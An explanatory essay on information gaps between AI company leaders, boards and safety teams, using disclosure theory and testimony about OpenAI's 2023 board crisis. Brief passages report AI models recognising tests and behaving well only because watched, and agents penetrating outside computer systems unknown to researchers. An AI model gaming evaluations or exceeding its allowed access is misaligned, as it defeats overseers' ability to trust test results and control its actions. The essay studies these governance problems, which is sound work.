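# Information asymmetry between leadership, boards and safety teams in frontier AI companies

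## Who knows what inside a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Outside China, the main ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In each company, directors supervise the chief executive, and safety staff look for ways the models could do serious harm. Both groups are responsible for checking management, but they often know less than the managers do. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one party to a relationship has information that matters to the other but that the other lacks.

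Frontier AI companies have the same basic legal structure as any large American company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board of directors selects and oversees the company's leaders, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage everybody else. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Management is the chief executive and the senior executives who run the company day to day. Some directors are also executives, but an independent director is not an employee and has no major financial tie to the company. The safety team consists of employees who find, measure or reduce the dangers of the models, so its members work for managers whose plans their findings may disrupt. The team's work usually follows a safety framework, the company's published rules for testing models for severe dangers and deciding how to respond to the results.

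### One test result on its way up

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher tests whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help, using forty practice networks. The model gets into eleven. On three more it stops one step short, and the researcher suspects that it would have succeeded with better tools or another week of work. In a few of the logs, the model writes that this is probably a test. The researcher records all of this in twenty pages of notes.

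The safety lead has a dozen tests to report and writes that, on one of them, the model solved 11 of 40 tasks and stayed below the company's danger threshold, with some uncertainty. The chief executive, who has to settle a launch date, reads in a memo that safety testing is complete and found nothing to block release. Some weeks later, the directors see a slide with a row of green boxes.

Nobody in this story lied. Summaries have to leave things out, because a director cannot read twenty pages on every test. But the first summary omitted the near misses and the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which were perhaps the most important things the researcher learned.

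The result might also never have reached the board. The researcher may run out of time to test the model properly. The safety lead may hold back a worrying result until someone has repeated the test, which is good scientific practice but can also be a convenient reason to delay. The chief executive may consider the matter operational and leave it off the board's agenda, and directors who do not know about the test have no reason to ask for the result.

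OpenAI once planned to have an internal advisory group send its safety recommendations to the company's leaders and the board at the same time, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a digest of early press coverage. The chief executive could not then withhold a recommendation from the directors, who could overrule the company's leaders. However, the directors would still receive only the recommendation, not the twenty pages behind it.

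### Three gaps

The board knows less than management, partly because management writes most of what directors read and partly because directors work part-time. Some of those who oversee safety also have demanding jobs elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo, on OpenAI's board, runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Vas Narasimhan, on Anthropic's board, runs the drug maker Novartis.

Management in turn knows less than its technical staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the board committee responsible for safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point hardly depends on their word, because whoever runs a test sees the result first, including the parts that never reach a summary.

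Safety staff work closely with the models and know their dangers, but they know less than management about when the next model will ship, how much computing power each team will get, and what the company has promised customers and investors. If they learn of a launch date ten days ahead, they have only ten days to run tests, and if they don't know about a contract, they can't warn anyone that it makes delay expensive. The chief executive understands the commercial pressure better than the dangers. The board has to weigh the two but has the least direct knowledge of either.

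### Four ways for information to fail

When a board turns out not to have known something important, any of four things may have gone wrong.

- Nobody produced the information. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) penetrated outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's own researchers, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).
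- Somebody had it and did not pass it on. A safety lead keeps the eleven break-ins out of the monthly report because a retest is due.
- Somebody passed it on in misleading form. An executive writes that the model passed its safety tests and omits that the testers had only four days.
- It arrived and the directors did not understand it. They read that a model solved 11 of 40 tasks, and none of them can tell whether that is alarming.

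These can look identical to a board, but they need different remedies. A right to see documents does not help if nobody ran the test. A director with a doctorate in machine learning can interpret a result, but only if it reaches the board. The blame also differs. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid, which accused him of withholding or shading information rather than failing to collect it.

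### Why AI companies are harder to oversee

Banks and drug companies have information gaps too, and they have had decades to develop ways to manage them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the most common approach, the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge them, roughly as a safety team does. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of management that gives the board evidence-backed assurance that the controls exist and work. Schuett reports that most listed companies use the model, while frontier AI developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. These developers would be hard to supervise even with all three lines in place.

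Safety test results are hard to interpret. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably when developers scale up a model, and can go undetected. If a model fails a task, that shows only that it did not succeed with the tools and instructions it was given. Models have also begun to recognise tests, as Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, was among the first to notice. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Researchers get round this partly by reading the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that this opportunity is disappearing and that the industry does not yet know how to safely develop a model it cannot monitor. A director who asks for safety results will therefore get much less conclusive evidence than a drug trial provides.

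The models also change within weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses four Anthropic models while considering what caused one slow quarter at the company: Fable and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A board that meets every three months can easily be reading about a model the company has already replaced.

An AI company can put a new model to work on its own code and research before any customer sees it, and some of the most serious worries are about this period. Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), fears that the resulting acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control. If he is right, a board that reviews models at launch is reviewing them too late.

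Secrecy is the most awkward of these features because there are good reasons for it. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help an attacker do the same, and the model itself is worth stealing. Anthropic gives "nation-state level" protection as an example of what its overseers should make leaders care about. Companies therefore restrict who sees what, but the same restrictions can keep an embarrassing fact from directors and colleagues. People without access cannot tell whether a given restriction is there for security or to hide something embarrassing.

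### Who oversees management in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the stockholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. This power is a strong check on paper, but the two boards consist mostly of the same people. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman sits on both. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance, but it also leaves the Foundation with little independent view of the company.

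The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board is responsible for safety. When OpenAI (2024) announced the first version of the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he helped oversee his own work. By September, he was no longer a member, and the chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) listed the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and reported that the committee could now delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. D'Angelo and Nakasone were still members in 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, and Christiano joined in September 2026. Under the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, not only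 launches.

The committee's two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, can observe the company's board but have no vote on it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with California's attorney general lets Kolter attend all the board's meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions. Access to the board's information is useful only to the extent that management keeps the board informed.

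Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a different body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its special class of stock lets it elect a majority of the directors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees in October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left it to become an Anthropic executive. Christiano was one of the original trustees, but none of these four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

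The board below it has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), lists who fills them. Common stockholders elect Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares elect Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant in early October, so the board could split three to three and the chief executive would break the tie. In late October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

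The trustees' own right to information is hard to judge. Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, and Kahn adds that trustees advise its leaders on major decisions about risk. Neither gives them a right to see test results. The trust agreement might, but loops notes that it is not public. The balance of power is also shifting, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, would give a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

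The boards that oversee Google DeepMind and Meta's AI work are also responsible for much larger businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through special shares. A test result has to pass through both DeepMind's and Google's management before it reaches Alphabet's board, which also has to deal with advertising, cloud computing and antitrust cases. Meta has fewer layers of management, but Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chair of the board and holder of most of the votes, so he can replace the directors who supervise him.

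xAI has had new overseers since its merger with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI merger* (2026), an article for people who insure directors, treats the deal as a migration of AI risk: xAI's legal and regulatory troubles became the business of SpaceX's board. That board owes its seats to Musk, whose shares let him control the election of every director, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its own listing. Several directors have long ties to him. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* describes one, Ira Ehrenpreis, who also sits on the board of Musk's car company Tesla; SpaceX reviewed those ties and concluded that he met the Nasdaq exchange's standard for independence. Better information would help such a board less than it would help OpenAI's or Anthropic's. "Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk," writes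 Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, and that would hold however much the directors knew.

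## What economic theory says about when managers inform their boards

A chief executive whom the board can dismiss has a reason to be careful about what to tell it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s using simple mathematical models in which one party has information, another makes a decision, and their interests differ somewhat. The models show what follows from their assumptions. They are not about AI and are not evidence of what happened at OpenAI or any other company.

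*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of strategic communication into two families. In the first, the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever it receives, as when a chief executive gives directors the test logs. In the second, the informed party can say anything and its statements prove nothing, as when the chief executive tells directors that testing went well.

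### When the board has only management's word

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of unverifiable reports. A sender observes a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Each knows what the other wants. The paper looks for equilibria, which are patterns of reporting and responding in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

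Suppose the risk from a new AI model, *r*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the manager knows *r*. The board chooses a level of precaution and wants it to equal *r*, since less would be reckless and more would waste time and money. The manager wants *r* − 0.1, perhaps because a delay would cost her a bonus. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the precaution chosen and the precaution it wanted.

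The manager cannot credibly report an exact number. If the board believed her, she would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4 and get exactly the precaution she wanted. A board that understood this would add 0.1 to every number she reported, so she would report 0.3 instead, and the board would have to add more.

A rough report can be credible, however. Suppose that the manager says only whether the risk is below or above some cut-off *a*. If she says "below", the board's best guess is the middle of the lower range, so it sets precaution at *a*/2. If she says "above", it sets precaution at (1 + *a*)/2. She will report truthfully on both sides of the cut-off only if, exactly at the cut-off, she does not care which message she sends. The precaution she wants there, *a* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the board's two responses:

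*a* − 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2]

The solution is *a* = 0.7. If the manager says "below 0.7", the board will set precaution at 0.35, and if she says "above 0.7", it will set precaution at 0.85. Suppose the true risk is 0.8, so she would like precaution of 0.7. Since 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is, she admits that the risk is high, although the board will then be more careful than she would like.

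She cannot credibly report anything more precise. With more cut-offs, by the same reasoning, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have lengths *L*, *L* − 0.4 and *L* − 0.8. These add up to 1 only if *L* is about 0.73, which would give the top range a negative length.

For a general bias *b*, the two-message cut-off is 0.5 + 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1 and no level of risk lies above it. At that bias or any larger one, the manager says the same thing whatever she knows, and the board learns nothing. Smaller biases allow more detail. A bias of 0.05 allows three ranges of risk, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven.

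Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only the range that contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, games of this type can also have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to make the messages informative. This could happen even between a board and a manager with nearly identical aims.

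Directors see a row of green boxes partly because reports to them must be brief, and Crawford and Sobel's result suggests another reason. If management would like directors to worry a little less, directors who cannot check a precise figure learn no more from it than from a coloured box, so asking for more precision would not help.

The manager loses from this too. In the worked case her average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit to reporting the exact risk every time. She would gladly make that commitment before seeing a result, but would then want to slightly misstate the risk once she had seen one. Even a self-interested management therefore has some reason to let somebody else report the number.

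The model simplifies how real companies work. The manager knows the risk exactly, but much of a real test report may consist of doubts. She meets the board only once, so she has no reputation to protect, and she faces no penalty for lying, whereas a real chief executive may lose the job for it. The board also knows how biased she is. A real executive may want to launch on time, fear a disaster and believe that a rival would be more careless. Directors who cannot tell which of these motives is strongest do not know how much bias to correct for.

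*Noisy talk* adds random communication errors to the model and finds that a small amount of noise can make the parties better off at almost every level of bias, assuming quadratic losses and a uniform range of risks, as in the worked case. Roughly, a listener who knows that an alarming message might be a mistake reacts to it less sharply, which can make the sender more willing to send it. This doesn't justify making safety reports less accurate, but it suggests that a board that reacts too strongly to every warning may discourage managers from raising others.

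### When management can prove what it says

The analysis changes if the manager can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed this case as a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product, which he may disclose, hide or describe vaguely, but whatever he says must be true.

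Suppose a manager has a test result whose severity lies anywhere from 0 to 1, and wants the board to think it is as low as possible. If the board at first assumes that an undisclosed result has average severity, 0.5, every manager with a result below 0.5 will disclose it, because the truth looks better than silence. Only results above 0.5 then remain hidden, so the board should take silence to mean about 0.75. Managers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore disclose as well, and silence comes to mean 0.875. The process continues until only the worst possible result is left, and hiding that achieves nothing because the board already assumes it.

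Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to any report and cannot vow to ignore it. Economists call this result unravelling. When evidence is verifiable, the size of the conflict of interest hardly matters. A manager who wanted no precaution at all would still hand over such evidence to a sceptical board, whereas a bias of 0.25 was enough to make the unverifiable reports worthless.

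Unravelling starts only if management expects directors to treat a missing result as a terrible one and act accordingly. In an AI company, that could mean delaying a launch because a result is missing from a table. Directors must also be able to detect that something is missing. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Milgrom also considered a salesman who has *N* pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only *k* of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. If a company has run forty tests and the directors have time for five, they see the five most reassuring. Directors who understand this aren't misled on average, because they assume that each omitted result is no better than the worst one they were shown. But they still don't learn what the other thirty-five tests found. In Milgrom's model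 this matters only moderately, since all the data are evidence about one underlying quality. Safety tests measure different dangers, and one terrible result may matter more than thirty-nine good ones, so the omitted results are the ones the board most needs to see.

### When the board does not know which results exist

Milgrom suggested relaxing his assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but did not develop the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming future earnings. One answer is that the market may not know whether the manager has any news. A Duke University lecture (2025), which traces the argument through Dye and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon, calls this the "benefit of doubt", because investors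 cannot tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news.

The effect can be calculated. Keep severity equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let the manager hold a result with probability *q*. If she has no result, she cannot prove that she has none. She discloses results up to a cut-off *t* and withholds anything worse, so silence can mean two things:

- With probability 1 − *q*, no result exists, and the expected severity is 0.5.
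- With probability *q*(1 − *t*), she is hiding a result above *t*, and its expected severity is (1 + *t*)/2.

The board averages the two, weighting each by its probability, to decide what to make of silence. At the cut-off, the manager must do equally well by disclosing *t* and by saying nothing, so that average must equal *t*:

[(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [1 − *qt*] = *t*

This simplifies to *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = [1 − √(1 − *q*)]/*q*.

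| Chance that a result exists (*q*) | Cut-off (*t*) | Share of results the manager hides | Chance that silence conceals a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

When the board thinks there is a 50% chance that a result exists, the manager can hide the worst 41% of results. When it thinks the chance is 90%, she can hide only the worst 24%. As this probability, *q*, approaches 1, the share she can hide approaches zero, and she discloses everything, as in Milgrom's model.

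Running more tests doesn't by itself make the manager disclose bad results. When *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance that she is withholding a bad result barely changes, from 21% to 22%, because she now has more results to hide. But if directors have a reliable list of the tests that staff completed, *q* equals 1 for every test on the list, and they can infer that any missing result is bad. In the model, the manager then discloses the results even if the list itself contains none, provided that she can't tamper with it and the directors treat missing results with suspicion.

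In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) adapts Crawford and Sobel's model of unverifiable reports so that the sender must spend resources to learn the facts. The sender then reports everything she knows but chooses to learn less, since there is little point in gathering detail that nobody will believe. A manager can therefore be candid and still leave the board uninformed, because she never ran certain tests. A record of completed tests would not fix this on its own, so directors would also need some say over which tests the company must run.

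Disclosure costs also weaken the unravelling. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, cited in a Duke University lecture, a manager stays silent unless the news is good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. In an AI company, that cost may be a security risk, which gives a manager with a bad result another excuse for silence.

Rules against misleading reports can also lead managers to disclose less. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a model by Anne Beyer and Ronald Dye in which a manager has two relevant pieces of information and wants investors to value the firm highly. If the law forbids half-truths, a manager who wants to disclose one piece must also disclose the other, and may prefer to disclose neither. Under a strict ban, an executive who wanted to report that a model passed its tests would also have to admit that the testers had only four days. The executive could avoid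 that admission by sending no memo, so the ban works better when the memo is compulsory.

### Why a tougher board may hear less

In the models so far, the manager gains nothing from a well-informed board except relief from suspicion. Real directors also give advice, and "A Theory of Friendly Boards" (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models a board that both advises and monitors. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the same information helps the directors monitor and perhaps overrule the chief executive. An independent board monitors harder, so a chief executive has more to fear from informing it.

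To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that a chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 30 if the board overrules her. If sharing the facts raises the chance of being overruled by 20 percentage points, her expected loss is 6, which is less than the advice is worth, so she shares them. A tougher board would use the same facts to overrule her more often, so sharing them might raise the chance by 40 points. Her expected loss would then be 12, so she would keep the facts to herself, and the tougher board would know less than the lenient one.

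Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. This holds only if the chief executive controls the information, values the directors' advice, and faces directors who both advise and monitor. If the board has another source for the same facts, silence protects the chief executive much less. The advice may also be worth little when directors know far less about AI than the people they advise. A director who understands the technology has more to offer in return for candour but is also better able to spot a bad plan, so expertise could make the chief executive either more or less candid.

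A more basic difficulty in applying the result to safety is that the model judges boards by how well shareholders do, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who own no shares. A friendly board could therefore be best for investors but bad for everyone else. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors about their Dual Roles*, used a large survey of directors to examine whether the advisory role encourages chief executives to share information, which theory alone cannot settle.

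### Formal authority and real authority

A board may have the legal right to block a decision and still have no influence over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". They use differences in information to explain why one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, and the first example they list is a board of directors supervising management.

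A principal (here the board) and an agent (here the manager) must choose one project or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one is bad enough that neither would want to pick blindly. The manager's effort gives her a probability *e* of learning everything about the projects, and the board's effort gives it a probability *E* of doing the same. If the board learns, it picks the project it prefers. If only the manager learns, she recommends the one she prefers, and the board approves it because it has no better information. If neither learns, they choose no project.

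Suppose the manager learns the facts 80% of the time and the part-time directors only 10% of the time. The board has all of the formal authority, but it exercises real authority only in the 10% of cases where the directors know enough to make their own choice. It approves the manager's proposal in 72% of cases, and nobody proposes anything in the remaining 18%. If the two sides favour the same project half the time, then in 36% of all cases the board approves a project it would have rejected had it known more.

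Directors make this worse by trusting management. In the model, the board investigates less when it believes that the manager is well informed and shares its interests, and more when the stakes are higher. This is sensible because investigating takes effort, but a board that trusts management wrongly is then less likely to discover its mistake.

Aghion and Tirole show that several ordinary features of organisations shift real authority downwards. A principal who supervises too many activities cannot learn enough about any of them. Urgency has the same effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up much of its useful life, so the principal makes only a cursory investigation. That reasoning fits an industry that replaces its models within months. Directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Adding directors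 may not help, because when several principals share the gains from checking, each may leave the work to the others. A larger group does better, however, if no single member can investigate very much alone.

Part of the paper deals with candour and reaches Adams and Ferreira's conclusion through a different argument. Suppose the manager already has information that would make the board's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes the board more likely to learn the facts and impose its own choice. If the board's favourite project gives the manager a fraction *β* of the benefit she would get from her own favourite, she gains from sharing only if *β* is greater than *e*, her own chance of learning the facts and getting her way. A manager who learns the facts 80% of the time keeps quiet if the board's choice would give her 30% of that benefit, but shares the information if it would give her 90%.

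If the board gave up its right to overrule her, the manager in this model would never lose by informing it, since informed directors could then only help. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in richer versions of the model. Giving up that right is also not much use for safety, since they mention that the agent might make very bad decisions as a reason for the principal to keep formal authority. However, they also find that when the two sides largely agree and communication takes some effort, a manager who answers to a board may tell it more than an independent one would.

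Closer monitoring does not always reduce candour or discourage good work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model, in which nobody knows the right project in advance, with models of cheating, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, in which everyone knows what counts as wrong. In those models, more checking makes people behave better. Both situations arise in AI companies. Directors can check compliance, such as whether staff ran the tests that the safety framework requires, with little risk of stifling initiative. The manager's willingness to investigate and explain matters more when the question is open, such as whether a new training method is worth its dangers.

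The model greatly simplifies knowledge by assuming that each side understands either everything or nothing, so nobody misreads a result and no director draws the wrong lesson from a slide they only partly understand. A single number, *β*, represents all of the manager's mixed feelings about the board's preferred choice. The board approves proposals it does not understand only because it expects the average proposal to be no worse than doing nothing.

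For dangerous technology, that last assumption may be wrong, and a footnote in the paper explains what changes if it is. If one of the possible projects would leave the board worse off than no project, and the manager's information is verifiable, even an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until the manager proves that her proposal is not the harmful one. A safety committee that can delay a launch could use the delay in the same way, as long as management believes that it would wait.

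## Sworn testimony and documents about OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors told Sam Altman in a video call that they had dismissed him as chief executive. He returned to the job five days later. His dismissal is the only known case of a frontier AI company's board removing its chief executive for keeping information from it, and several of the people involved have since had to describe it under oath in a lawsuit.

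The board had six members at the time. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner (who studies AI policy at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). Sutskever and the three independent directors voted Altman out.

### The witnesses and the verdict

In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition in October 2025. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, jurors watched video depositions by Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. Sutskever and Altman testified in person, as did Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023.

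The verdict did not settle whose account was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. A decision on the merits might not have settled the question either, because Altman's candour with his directors was a side issue in a case about whether the founders had betrayed a charity.

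Every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over Altman's dismissal and have that decision to defend. Zilis has four children with Musk and works at his company Neuralink. Murati runs a rival AI company. Altman could have lost his job, because Musk wanted the court to remove him. Sutskever also runs an AI company, but he still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some financial reason not to damage its chief executive. Testifying under oath discourages lying, but a witness can still honestly repeat someone else's mistake.

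### Five episodes

More than one event led to Altman's dismissal. Toner testified that the directors saw a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Five episodes recur in accounts of that pattern, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some of it is trial testimony. The rest comes from an interview Toner gave in May 2024, Keach Hagey's March 2025 account in *The Wall Street Journal*, and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*.

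| Episode | Form of the evidence | Who had direct knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Sworn testimony by Toner and Zilis; Toner's interview | Toner and Zilis, as directors at the time |
| Approval of three GPT-4 features, late 2022 | Hagey's reporting | Toner, who reportedly checked the records |
| GPT-4 test in India, late 2022 | *The New Yorker* on McCauley; sworn testimony by Toner about a Microsoft release | Staff; the directors learned of it afterwards |
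| Ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, discovered in 2023 | Toner's interview; Hagey's reporting | Toner, on what Altman had told the board |
| Review of GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023 | Sworn testimony by Murati, Toner and Sutskever | Murati and Toner, on what Altman told them; Sutskever had none |

The account of ChatGPT's launch has the firmest support. Toner testified that directors learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had said the same in an interview two years earlier, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Zilis recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'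 distrust* (2026). Both women were describing their own knowledge.

Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection. Management could also reasonably have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to mention to the board, because ChatGPT was a chat version of a type of model that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the company presented it as a research preview. But directors who hear only about the launches that management expects to matter are relying on management's forecasts, and in this case the forecast would have been badly wrong.

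The claim about GPT-4 features concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. Hagey reported that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Of the five episodes, this is the clearest example of a director checking a claim by management against a record, and asking was apparently enough to get the record. It doesn't show that Altman knew the statement was false, since he could have confused features awaiting approval with approved ones, but directors who relied on it would have been wrong about two of the features.

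At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB had approved it. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz that it was "kind of completely ignored". *OpenAI #16*, from the newsletter Mowshowitz publishes as thezvi, quotes their *New Yorker* account at length.

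Toner testified that she had learned Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the DSB's approval. She seems to have been referring to the same test, although Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report on that day of the trial, does not mention India. In 2024, Microsoft at first denied to *The New York Times* that its Indian tests had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that they had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the DSB had not reviewed them beforehand. The evidence that the test lacked approval is therefore fairly strong. It is less clear when Altman learned of the test, or whether he deliberately left it out of his briefing.

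The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Toner said in her interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Hagey, the board first got a hint of this in the summer of 2023, when a director overheard people discussing the fund at a dinner party. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman earned nothing from the fund, and it transferred ownership to someone else in 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is true, directors need to know about such an arrangement to judge whether it is harmless.

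Altman did disclose other interests. Zilis testified about a proposal for OpenAI to buy power from Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men told the board about their stakes and did not vote. Zilis was still uneasy because Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale, and she called the deal "super out of left field". The directors knew the relevant facts about the conflict of interest, but the technology was difficult to judge.

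According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Hagey had reported the same story about GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. In Hagey's account, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such opinion.

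It is uncertain whether OpenAI released Turbo without a review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Toner testified that the model was released without a DSB review and that Altman told the board it didn't need one. But *The Verge*, reporting on Murati's deposition, said she made sure the model was reviewed. If she did, she caught what was, by her account, a false statement to her from Altman, and OpenAI did not release an unreviewed model.

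The India and Turbo episodes took place about a year apart and involve different accusations against Altman, though press reports sometimes merge them because both concern a version of GPT-4 and a missing DSB approval. Altman is accused of saying nothing about a test that Microsoft ran in India, and of saying something untrue about Turbo, which OpenAI released itself. A rule that staff must report every unapproved test directly to the directors might have exposed the Indian test. To check his statement about Turbo, the directors needed to see the lawyers' advice itself or the DSB's records.

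Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert, about Turbo. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing the model without review and falsely saying that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyers would prove those facts, so his opinion is not evidence that the conduct took place.

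### Altman's answer

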